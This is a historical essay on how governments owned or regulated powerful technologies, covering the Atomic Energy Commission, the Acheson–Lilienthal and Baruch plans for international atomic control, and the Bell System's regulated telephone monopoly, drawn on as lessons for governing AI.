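In 1954 the Health and Safety Laboratory was looking for cheaper ways to dispose of contaminated scrap, which the industry was storing, burying, burning or dropping in the sea. It was considering burning low-level waste in the open at isolated sites, and its early results suggested no danger to health.

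The U.S. Treasury's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026) puts the Energy Department's expected clean-up costs at $538.6 billion on September 30, 2025, about four-fifths of the federal government's environmental liabilities. The figure also covers facilities that the commission's successors still use, so the commission did not cause all of it. But it excludes the cost of cleaning up sites where no workable method exists, and some monitoring after 2100.

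The total liability is very uncertain. According to the Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), the department's auditors accepted the accounts except for parts of the clean-up estimate at four places, including Hanford and Savannah River. Congress's audit office, GAO, calculates that treating Hanford's remaining low-activity waste with grout, a kind of cement, could save up to $210 billion, nearly two-fifths of the total.

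A private owner would probably have gone bankrupt long before paying such a bill, and the state cannot escape it that way. But the commission's managers did not have to set money aside in the 1950s for costs that taxpayers would meet in the 2020s, so bombs seemed cheaper than they were.

### What civilian ownership achieved

The commission kept control of the nuclear material and, under Truman, of nearly all the finished weapons. In 1954 it turned its materials accounting branch into a separate division, and it set up another division to check whether contractors, licensees and its own officials were obeying the law.

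No private trade in atomic weapons developed. American companies that built military aircraft could seek foreign buyers with the government's permission. Dow and General Electric had much of the knowledge needed to make a bomb, but they owned no plant, material or weapons that they could sell. Heavy penalties for disclosure also helped prevent a trade, so government ownership was not the only reason.

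Domestic control could not stop other countries from developing atomic energy. In December 1953 Eisenhower told the United Nations that the Soviet Union had ended the American monopoly. Losing the monopoly also changed the argument about civilian atomic power.

### Private reactors and public insurance

Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954 mostly for prestige, as the country did not urgently need the electricity. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build power stations first, and Commissioner Thomas Murray warned that countries short of electricity would drift towards the Soviet side if it built them first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence and see much of the technical information that the 1946 Act had kept from them. An applicant needed one licence to build a plant and another to run it.

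The government kept ownership of the fuel and lent it to companies. In January 1955 the commission offered to waive the charge for borrowing fuel for seven years, do research in its own laboratories and pay for some of the companies' research. The companies would pay to build the plants. By August five utilities or groups of utilities had announced plans to build plants, two of them without federal help.

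This was more than the commission had expected, but Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the commission, thought progress was too slow. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed that the government itself build six pilot plants, each of a different design. Congress narrowly rejected the bill.

Insurance was a bigger obstacle. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other industry but too little for a serious accident. General Electric told the Joint Committee that without further cover it would stop work on a plant it was building for a utility. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of federal cover for each accident, which brought the limit to $560 million unless Congress voted more. Senator Clinton Anderson had picked the figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry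 an unlimited commitment. The commission had objected that nobody could reliably estimate the damage from an accident.

The law guaranteed victims some compensation, but it also shifted much of the financial risk from the companies to taxpayers and, above the limit, to the victims themselves. This was a subsidy, and the industry's own testimony suggests private nuclear power would have stalled without it. In 1964 Congress went further and let companies own nuclear fuel.

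By 1962 six sizeable power reactors were running, two of them built without subsidy, but none could compete with coal on cost. Then in 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete 515-megawatt station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money and did. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. But they had created a market. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up 49 percent of the generating capacity they bought.

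### Promoter and regulator

The 1954 Act gave the commission three jobs: making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. In a history published by the commission's successor, Walker and Wellock conclude that a single agency could not combine them.

The conflict became public in 1956. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. This type of reactor is designed to make more fissionable material than it consumes. The commission's outside safety advisers reported that they did not know enough to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. In June, before the commission had decided whether to grant a permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress while defending his budget that he would attend the ground-breaking on August 8.

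Murray disclosed the advisers' doubts the next day. The Joint Committee asked for their report, and the commission offered it only if the committee kept it confidential. The commission refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy, saying the report was an internal document. On August 2 the commissioners voted three to one for a "conditional" permit, with Murray against. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme.

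Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, asked his staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate atomic energy. They recommended against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Instead he added reforms to the insurance bill that made the reports of the commission's advisers on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The hearings were a weak check because, according to Fenton's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2023), objectors could not see commission files that might reveal safety concerns.

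The Joint Committee was a weak check too. It attacked the commission's secrecy, but it also wanted reactors quickly and kept threatening to make the commission build them. Because every atomic bill went through this one committee, Congress offered little organised opposition to its push for reactors.

The boom in orders then overwhelmed the regulators. Between 1965 and 1970 their staff grew by about 50 percent and their caseload by about 600 percent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. Manufacturers were also selling reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when nobody had run one larger than about 200.

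Larger reactors posed a new safety problem. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it can melt if cooling fails. In small plants, experts trusted the containment building to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. In 1967 a commission task force accepted that in large plants melted fuel might break through the building. Safety now depended on preventing a meltdown, which required an emergency system to flood the core with water if a pipe broke.

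The commission had barely tested emergency cooling systems, and it had moved money from safety research on existing reactors to its favourite project, the breeder. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tried emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long. Steam pressure blocked about 90 percent of the water, which ran out through the break without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict the course of an accident. They did not prove that the systems in working plants would fail, because a real core was 144 inches long and differed in other ways. The commission tried to keep the results from the public and withheld them even from the Joint Committee, which it was legally required to keep informed.

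President Gerald Ford signed the law abolishing the commission on October 11, 1974. Two new agencies began work on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons, and became part of the new Energy Department in 1977.

An article by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) credits the split with making oversight credible. The commission is not a neutral judge of this, but oversight under the earlier arrangement had lacked credibility. The separation can also be undone. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects to presidential orders in 2025 that put the regulator under White House review and told it to set shorter deadlines for licences and consult the Defense and Energy Departments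 about radiation limits.

### Two readings of the record

One argument in the debate over AI is that state ownership stifled civilian nuclear power. The opinion article in The Hill that treats the commission as a warning also claims, according to OODA Loop's summary, that peaceful development could have cut the cost of electricity to nearly zero. The first claim has good support, because the commission spent far more on weapons and materials than on reactors, and companies told Congress in 1953 that secrecy was holding them back.

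The claim about nearly free electricity does not hold up. Strauss predicted power "too cheap to meter", but Walker and Wellock say that neither the commission nor the industry shared his view. When private companies were allowed into nuclear power in 1954, most hesitated because nuclear plants cost more than coal plants and might have accidents. The monopoly may have delayed civilian nuclear power by several years, but ending it did not remove those problems. Britain and the Soviet Union, the rivals American officials feared, were also running state programmes, which weakens the case against the monopoly.

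The other reading takes the 1954 Act as the model. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) argues that private development under one clear federal regulator let the United States lead in nuclear technology safely. Poneman likewise wants a comprehensive AI law early, because adding security to a technology after it has spread is costly. He does not want a new Manhattan Project, since private companies already hold most of the expertise and money.

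The 1954 Act produced an industry, as the plant orders of the late 1960s show. But the industry depended on federal research, fuel and insurance, and two manufacturers sold plants at a loss to get it started. The single regulator that The National Interest praises also approved the Detroit permit and hid the cooling tests. Congress took twenty years to separate regulation from promotion, so a law modeled on the 1954 Act should also separate them, as the 1974 law did.

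The government also kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons. It still owns the laboratories that design the bombs, and companies and universities still run them. Poneman counts more than 95,000 contractors at the Energy Department's laboratories, supervised "at least theoretically" by about 14,000 federal officials.

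## The Acheson–Lilienthal plan for international ownership and its failure

The Atomic Energy Commission's monopoly covered only the United States. In early 1946, while Congress was still debating whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy at home, the State Department asked a small group of advisers how the world might control it. They proposed an international public monopoly, in which a single body would own or manage every atomic activity in any country that could lead to a bomb.

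### The consultants

In December 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the American delegate would need a plan to present. On January 7 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, formed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. General Groves sat on it, along with Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen wartime science. The committee handed the work to five consultants.

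David Lilienthal led the group that designed the proposed worldwide public monopoly. He was chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that produced electricity. Robert Oppenheimer was the only physicist. The other three members were company executives: Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto, Harry Winne of General Electric, and Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, which was part of the Bell System's private monopoly.

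The five visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) says that they started far apart and expected only to list alternatives, but ended up unanimous. The result is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, though *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) credits Oppenheimer with most of the drafting. He also had to teach the others the physics. The State Department published the report in March as a basis for discussion, not as policy.

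### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants began with the obvious plan of 1945, a treaty against atomic bombs enforced by inspectors. They rejected it because peaceful and military work share most of the same steps. A reactor that generates power, for example, can also make plutonium for bombs. An inspector can see what a plant does but not what its owner intends to do with the product.

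The inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they were watching. They could not search effectively for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and an agency that only policed others would soon fall behind. Good scientists would not want the job. Barnard and colleagues compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined prohibition squads. They cited an estimate that one large enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individuals as well as instruments and accounts. They thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

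The main objection to national ownership was that it would create rivalry. If countries run their own dangerous plants, each will suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion gives each a reason to cheat. More inspection does not help much, because every visit implies doubt about the host's good faith.

International ownership was supposed to remove the need to judge intentions. If only an international authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the rules, whatever they say the ore is for, and other countries can treat the mine as a warning. The same applies to a reactor that makes plutonium or a plant that enriches uranium. It is much easier to spot a forbidden activity than to find out whether a lawful one is being misused.

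The consultants called this body the Atomic Development Authority. They wanted it to build and invent things, partly to attract able people. It would even research atomic explosives, so that nobody could surprise it. Its engineers would visit licensed reactors to give advice, and Barnard and colleagues expected them to notice more than an auditor would.

The plan still required some inspection. The authority's geologists would need access to every country, and if they suspected a hidden plant, they could take their evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let them in. Beyond that, the consultants relied on their judgment that nobody could hide the entire effort from the mine to the bomb. This was the weakest step in their argument. Within three and a half years, the Soviet Union had completed that effort and surprised most of American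 intelligence. However, the Americans had no right of access of the kind the plan proposed, so the Soviet success did not test the plan.

### Dangerous and safe activities

The plan depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can help make explosive material, but only with uranium to start the process. One official had reportedly predicted that people would soon get atomic energy from clay, and the consultants conceded that control would then be far harder. They also believed that rich uranium deposits occurred in only a few places, which turned out to be wrong, or at least too hopeful. By the 1950s prospectors had found so much ore that controlling the mines was no longer workable, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026).

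Barnard and colleagues classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb, or could do so after subtle alterations. Those problems were:

- obtaining the raw material;
- producing plutonium or uranium 235 in sufficient quantity and quality;
- turning that material into a weapon.

The authority would therefore have a monopoly on mining and refining uranium, enriching it, running reactors that made plutonium, and studying atomic explosives. Thorium could be controlled somewhat less strictly.

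Countries and their citizens could do the rest, mostly under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine and research, and run small research reactors. They could also build power stations of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, which the consultants considered a marginal case. The authority would lease the fuel and check that nobody could slip uranium or thorium into the reactor to make new explosive material.

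The safe power stations would need the dangerous plants to make their fuel, and those plants would generate power in the process. The authority's own reactors would generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from a safe station. Roughly half of the world's atomic power would therefore come from an international monopoly selling electricity inside national economies. Barnard and colleagues saw that this would be awkward and left the details to later negotiators.

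The Acheson–Lilienthal report expected the boundary between safe and dangerous activities to move. New discoveries could make a safe activity dangerous, and the authority would then have to take it back from whoever was doing it.

### Denaturing

The plan could class large power stations as safe only because of denaturing, an idea of Oppenheimer's. The authority would mix the fuel with another isotope of the same element. The mixture would still work in a reactor, but no method then known would make it work in an effective bomb. Isotopes of one element behave alike chemically, so a country could not recover the explosive by ordinary chemistry and would need a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. The consultants thought that a country diverting the fuel from one power station would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

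Newspapers and the public thought this was a safer guarantee than it was. In April, twelve Manhattan Project scientists and engineers convened by Groves issued a correction, which appears in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They agreed that building a separation plant and processing enough material would probably take one to three years, but a country that already had such a plant would need only months. Unless others could be reasonably sure that no such plant existed, it was unwise to count on even a year's delay. In some cases the added isotope would make a bomb much weaker but not prevent it. Oppenheimer and Thomas, two of the five consultants, signed this statement.

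The original report had mentioned most of these limits, but it was too optimistic in relying so heavily on an untested technique. Zaidi and Dafoe go further and write that denaturing is not technically possible. That is too sweeping for uranium, since most power stations today burn fuel that nobody can use in a bomb without enriching it first. But it is fair to say that denaturing could not have let large parts of the industry go almost unwatched.

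### Spreading the plants around

In 1946 every large atomic plant was in the United States. Other countries could either trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. The consultants wanted the international authority to build similar plants and stockpiles in several countries, so that no country had an advantage.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report assumed that the authority could not defend its property, since a United Nations guard would be only a token force. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would be protected because they had plants too and could respond. The authority would also keep its stocks of explosive material small and design its plants to be hard to convert to weapons production.

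If the system collapsed, several governments would hold plants they might never have built themselves, and a country without any would be no safer than before. Barnard and colleagues accepted this risk because they expected the American monopoly to end anyway. They reported that it was generally expected to last five to twenty years.

### Baruch's version and Gromyko's reply

In March 1946 President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to represent the United States at the United Nations commission. Baruch did not want to be what he called a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. On June 14 he presented his own version, *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

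Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention to ban atomic weapons. Countries would agree on controls only after the ban was in place, according to OSTI's *international control*, an Energy Department history.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The authority owns or leases deposits and does all the mining | The authority has "dominion" over supplies, in forms that vary with the deposit | Countries keep them |
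| Plants making explosive material | The authority owns and runs them | The authority manages them and owns what they make | Countries keep them |
| Safe uses | Countries, under licence | Countries, under licence | Countries, with an exchange of scientific information |
| Punishment | No scale of penalties | Swift and certain penalties for listed offences | Each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Left open | No veto to protect violators | The veto stays |
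| American bombs | Production stops at a stage still to be negotiated | Production stops and bombs go once controls work | Owners destroy all bombs within three months |

Baruch listed five offences: having or using a bomb, having or separating material fit for one, seizing the authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto punishment, and Baruch wanted them to give up that veto in atomic matters. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for a long debate.

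Baruch's change to ownership attracted less attention and may have been more important. The consultants had wanted the international authority to do all the mining. Baruch asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and as little interference as possible with existing private and state arrangements. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as handing mining and refining to private industry. The speech is vaguer than that, but it does allow for private mining and refining. If private companies may mine uranium, the existence of a mine is no longer a warning sign, and inspectors again have to determine whether a lawful business is doing something unlawful.

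Gromyko's position on punishment is less clear. In July he held to the principle that countries punish violators within their own borders, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report from that month. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered with a list of earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that by the end of the month Gromyko told a private meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions as well. It also reports him as saying that only cooperation, not inspection, could guarantee security. Lilienthal's group had agreed with him about inspection but concluded instead that countries should give up the plants.

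### How the talks failed

Each government wanted the other to take the first big risk. Gromyko's convention would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to a uranium survey while the Americans went on making bombs. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans should be allowed to keep making them.

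Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, had some sympathy with that question. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount, he argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium reserves, and that the United States was asking it to disclose both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

Most of this was already in the original report, although Zaidi and Dafoe call it a hidden American veto and treat it as one of Baruch's changes. Barnard and colleagues had made control of raw materials the authority's first job, refused to fix a date for ending bomb production, and assured American readers that their country would be ahead if the plan broke down at any point. Baruch kept the sequence but made its tone harsher.

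In July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch's speech, the American armed forces exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the tests as an example of rivalry between the army and the navy, so intimidating Moscow may not have been the main purpose. Even so, the tests were badly timed, since the United States had just offered to give up the bomb.

By the middle of the year neither government expected an agreement, and both were negotiating largely for propaganda. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory, then attacked both the plan and Baruch personally at the General Assembly. The commission had given itself until December 31 to report to the Security Council. On December 5 Baruch submitted a text for the report, which Gromyko forwarded to Moscow with the deadline (Gromyko (1946), in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*).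 From December 17 Gromyko stopped taking part in the debate, saying he needed more time for study (Columbia Journalism School, *1946*).

On December 30, ten members of the commission voted for the American principles, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions amounted to a rejection, because the plan could not go forward without Soviet consent. The talks continued, but by the middle of 1947 even Oppenheimer had given up and was urging Baruch's successor to withdraw from them. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

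### Competing explanations

The best-supported explanation is Stalin's determination to have a bomb. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think he was fully committed to building one after August 1945 and unlikely to accept any form of international control. He did not want foreign inspectors in the country. D. V. Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international authority would in practice be American. Forty years later the Soviet diplomat Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Such a late recollection is weak evidence by itself, but documents from the time support it. The Digital Archive's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, shows that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

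Oppenheimer thought this was an essential part of the answer but not all of it. He called Baruch's plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and complained that American leaders had never raised the matter directly with Soviet leaders at the highest level.

Baruch's insistence on the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy objection and gained the United States very little. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council approved. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was vital, so it was hard for him to back down. The original plan might not have done better. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in it, but gives no evidence, and the plan called for more foreign ownership on Soviet soil than Baruch's did and at least as many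 foreign geologists.

The American government was also less willing to give up the bomb than its proposals implied. Many officials saw it as the only way to defend Europe once American troops went home. Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one, and a government that expected such a long lead had little reason to trade it away. He based his prediction partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of output. The size of the Soviet economy should have worried anyone who shared his confidence. Its output in 1946 was about fourteen times the cost of the entire Manhattan Project, according to a calculation by Carl Shulman that Zaidi and Dafoe cite.

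Secrecy protected Groves's estimate from criticism. Bush, Conant and Szilard believed the Soviet Union could build a bomb much sooner, but security rules kept them from making their case properly. Few people knew how weak the American position was. In January 1946 the military drew up a plan to attack seventeen Soviet cities that called for 196 bombs including reserves, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

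Ordinary muddle also contributed to the plan's failure. Byrnes shut powerful members of Congress out of his early diplomacy, and they undermined it. Scientists spent much of 1946 fighting over the domestic Atomic Energy Act when they could have been looking for flaws in the international plan. Truman soon regretted appointing Baruch.

Better management would have improved the proposals, but it probably would not have produced a treaty. Any system open enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where the Soviet plants were, and some American generals favoured destroying those plants before they could produce a bomb. International ownership would not have avoided this problem, because the authority's staff would have learned the same things as inspectors. The consultants were right that rivalry makes inspection unworkable, but the rivals had to agree to their plan before it could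 reduce that rivalry.

### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this episode for the Centre for the Governance of AI, at Oxford, to see what lessons it might hold for governing other powerful technologies. Their study covers 1944 to 1951 and is the main work of its kind. Most of its nine lessons are about how governments behave, and only two concern the chances and risks of an agreement itself.

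Zaidi and Dafoe are most struck that a proposal for the United States to hand its most powerful weapon to an international body became official policy within a year of Hiroshima. They think this was possible because the technology was spectacularly disruptive and many people felt after the war that normal politics had failed.

Support for international control was broad but unreliable. At the end of 1944, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted to demand political reform inside the Soviet Union in exchange for atomic information. By September 1945 he had dropped the demand and was urging a simple agreement among the great powers. Others backed international control because it was popular, or because failed talks would make the Soviet Union look bad. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that reformers need such supporters because they hold much of the power, but should expect to lose them when circumstances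 change.

One lesson is about secrecy. Its main example is Groves, whose control of information let him win arguments he would have lost in open debate. Public opinion also mattered, but it was inconsistent. In September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, even though 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long.

Scientists had great influence while plans were being written but much less afterwards. They drafted the most detailed proposal, but they had no effective response when spy stories broke in February 1946 or when Truman picked Baruch a month later. Zaidi and Dafoe advise technical experts to spend more time on politics, even if their research suffers somewhat.

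They conclude that officials mostly muddled through when making policy. For example, Groves, who had insisted on secrecy, approved the publication of an official history of the bomb project in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. The last two lessons are that a workable agreement was very hard to reach and that even trying for one carried risks. The Americans might reveal secrets or upset Britain and France, and the Soviets might expose their plants to attack.

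Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not bomb the Soviet programme: the public was weary of war, the country had few bombs and poor intelligence about targets, and the Soviet army would probably have overrun much of Europe in response. They also think that American overconfidence discouraged an attack, because officials who expected a long monopoly saw no need to hurry. This overconfidence, which also weakened the case for a treaty, may therefore have helped to prevent a war.

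### Where the history is uncertain

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they rely mainly on other historians, above all Gregg Herken, and that there is much less work on Soviet decisions than on American ones. Their finding that no realistic deal was available depends heavily on what Stalin would have accepted, so it is less certain than their account of confusion in Washington.

Several of the study's other findings depend on points that historians still dispute. Baruch may have toughened the plan out of vanity, out of caution, to protect private business, or, as one historian suggests, because he wanted a propaganda ploy that the Soviets would refuse. How cynical his support for control was depends on which explanation is right. Historians also disagree about whether Soviet spying changed American policy or only public opinion. The leak that set off the spy scandal may have come from Groves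 or from the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and only a leak from Groves would support the study's picture of a general manipulating the press.

Two of Zaidi and Dafoe's claims look wrong. They suggest that officials about to leave office are good candidates for idealistic policies, citing Stimson and Byrnes. Stimson fits, though his motive is a guess. They say Byrnes set up Acheson's committee as one of his final acts after a demotion in December 1945, but he was still secretary of state when he received the finished report in March 1946. They also write that Truman considered a preventive strike after the Soviet hydrogen bomb test of 1953, but Eisenhower was president by then. Neither error affects their main argument about 1946.

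Zaidi and Dafoe list many limits to the comparison with AI. Besides AI's private ownership, they point to its great commercial value and to how widely knowledge of it is shared. They also think nuclear activity is easier to detect from outside. A country that is sure it can retaliate against a nuclear attack gains little from more nuclear weapons, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

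## The Bell System as a regulated private monopoly, 1907 to 1956

Chester Barnard, who helped design the plan for international ownership, ran a private telephone company that had almost no competition and charged prices controlled by public officials. The Bell System had been working towards this arrangement since 1907, when its new president offered to accept regulation if the public let one company run the network.

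### Vail's bargain

The telephone business had been competitive until then. One of Bell's main patents expired in January 1894, and about 6,000 independent companies opened over the following years, many in small towns and rural areas that Bell had ignored. Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, report that annual growth in telephone connections rose from 6 percent to 20 percent. By 1902 more than half of the cities with over 5,000 people had competing companies.

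Rival systems usually didn't connect, so a shop that wanted to reach everyone in town had to rent two telephones. Even so, customers who paid for both could typically reach five to ten times as many people as in Bell's monopoly years, and the two lines together cost less than one had then.

AT&T's prices, profits and share price all fell. By 1907 it had only about half the country's telephones, and bankers led by J.P. Morgan took control and made Theodore Vail president. Vail stopped trying to outbuild the independents and offered to buy them. If the owners refused, he offered to leave their territory, provided they stayed out of Bell's and connected to its long-distance lines.

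In 1908 AT&T began to advertise "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, Vail meant that any subscriber should be able to call any other, not that everyone should have a cheap telephone. He told shareholders in 1910 that rival exchanges wasted money on duplicate wires and switchboards, and that competition and regulation were "inconsistent with each other". AT&T dropped its long opposition to government price regulation, hoping in return for steady profits, easier access to capital and an answer to people who wanted the Post Office to own the telephones.

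Vail was in effect claiming that the telephone was a natural monopoly, and the evidence from his time is mixed. Operators connected calls by hand, and one switchboard could serve only about 10,000 lines, so a growing city needed more switchboards and expensive trunk lines between them. Government figures for 1916 show that larger companies spent more per telephone than smaller ones, which Janson and Yoo take as evidence against a natural monopoly. But a telephone in a big city reached far more people than one in a village, so the companies were not selling the same thing. The figures do not show whether two companies could have served the same city more cheaply than one.

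### The Kingsbury Commitment

Vail's purchases brought complaints from the independents, and in July 1913 the Justice Department filed an antitrust suit, according to the Telecom Antitrust Handbook's *Regulation of and Monopolization in Telecom and Media Markets*. Postmaster General Albert Burleson was meanwhile studying whether the government should own the telephones. On December 19 an AT&T vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the attorney general with three promises, now known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would:

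- sell its stake of roughly 30 percent in Western Union, the dominant telegraph company;
- stop buying independent telephone companies that competed with it;
- let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines.

AT&T avoided a breakup and kept everything it had already bought. The government ended Vail's control of the leading telegraph company, and the independents gained limited access to long-distance service. This access covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, each call cost an extra ten cents, and Bell subscribers could not use it to call an independent's customers.

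Bell's promise to stop buying competitors also weakened. In 1917 the Justice Department let Bell buy a competing system if it sold the same number of telephones elsewhere. Bell and the independents could then trade customers until each town had only one company. The Willis–Graham Act of 1921 let telephone companies merge with the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated railroads. By 1934 the commission had approved 271 of 274 requests.

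AT&T's own figures, which History of Computer Communications reproduces, show how Bell's purchases changed.

| Years | Telephones Bell bought from other companies | Telephones Bell sold to them |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 135,924 | 42,645 |
| 1913–1916 | 108,232 | 49,383 |
| 1917 | 131,853 | 10,333 |
| 1918–1919 | 161,436 | 181,982 |
| 1920 | 41,085 | 8,337 |
| 1921–1934 | 1,118,447 | 150,677 |

Janson and Yoo argue that the Kingsbury Commitment slowed Bell down, though many historians dismiss it as ineffective. The figures partly support Janson and Yoo, since Bell bought fewer telephones in the four years from 1913 than in 1912 alone. However, the drop began before Kingsbury wrote his letter, so the threat of a lawsuit may have mattered as much as the promise.

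Bell's share of American telephones rose from 64 percent in 1921 to 83 percent in 1939, when it also had 98 percent of the long-distance wire. Mergers directly explain only part of the rise. Between 1921 and 1934 Bell bought about 970,000 more telephones than it sold, equal to 7 percent of the nearly 14 million in service in 1921.

Separate companies could also form a connected network. Wisconsin had about a thousand independent telephone companies in 1919. The state banned duplicate systems and required the companies to connect with one another, and the head of its regulatory commission told Congress that costs there were low.

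### A year of federal control

The United States has tried federal control of the telephone once, during the First World War. Postmaster General Albert Burleson had wanted permanent government ownership since 1913. In June 1918, with telegraph workers threatening to strike, he told Congress that federal control was necessary to stop spies and protect military communications. President Woodrow Wilson gave assurances that he would use the power only if there was a strike, and the House of Representatives voted for it by 222 to 4. There was no strike, but on July 22 Wilson issued a proclamation putting every telephone and telegraph system in the country under Burleson's control from the end of the month.

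The shareholders kept their companies, so this was not nationalization. The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson told the companies' officers to carry on as before. In December he handed operations to a board of four industry executives, two of them from AT&T. The government agreed to cover AT&T's taxes, interest, depreciation and usual dividend of $8 a share, and to bear any loss.

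Burleson shared Vail's belief in a single system. He ordered companies to plan mergers and appointed a two-man committee to arrange them. One member was Kingsbury, whose letter had promised that AT&T would stop buying its competitors. Burleson approved 34 mergers. Janson and Yoo consider him, rather than Vail, a significant force behind the return of monopoly. That may be true of individual towns, but Bell sold more telephones than it bought in both 1918 and 1919, so purchases did not increase its national share in those years.

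Supporters of government ownership had expected lower prices, since the Post Office did not need a profit. Within a month Burleson approved a charge of $5 to $15 for installing a telephone, which AT&T had long wanted. He cut it to $3.50 after the armistice. Long-distance rates rose about 20 percent in January 1919, and in March he approved increases in local rates. Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* estimates that the local increases raised Bell's revenue from local service by 14 percent. All the increases together were worth about $40 million a year to Bell, or 12 percent of its revenue.

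Government control probably did not cause most of these increases. Consumer prices were rising by about 17 percent a year, AT&T's payroll had grown by more than half since 1915, and the price of copper had doubled by 1917. Kingsbury told Congress that the government lost money because rates rose later than expenses. The Treasury paid Bell about $9 million to cover the loss.

Regulators in about ten states persuaded courts to block some of the increases, and the case reached the Supreme Court. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Control of Telephone Communications* (1937), AT&T lent one of its senior lawyers to the Post Office, and he prepared the government's arguments while AT&T's general counsel directed the case from the background. On June 2, 1919, the court upheld the new rates. Vail then stepped up his campaign to get the network back, with a bill that would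 have kept the higher rates for another year, but Congress allowed four months.

By then federal control had few supporters. Customers resented the higher rates, and state commissions resented losing their power to set them. Telephone operators in New England had gone on strike in April, and Burleson had refused to recognise a right to strike against the government. The law had limited federal control to the war, and the companies got their networks back at midnight on July 31, 1919. Proposals for government ownership never again won much support.

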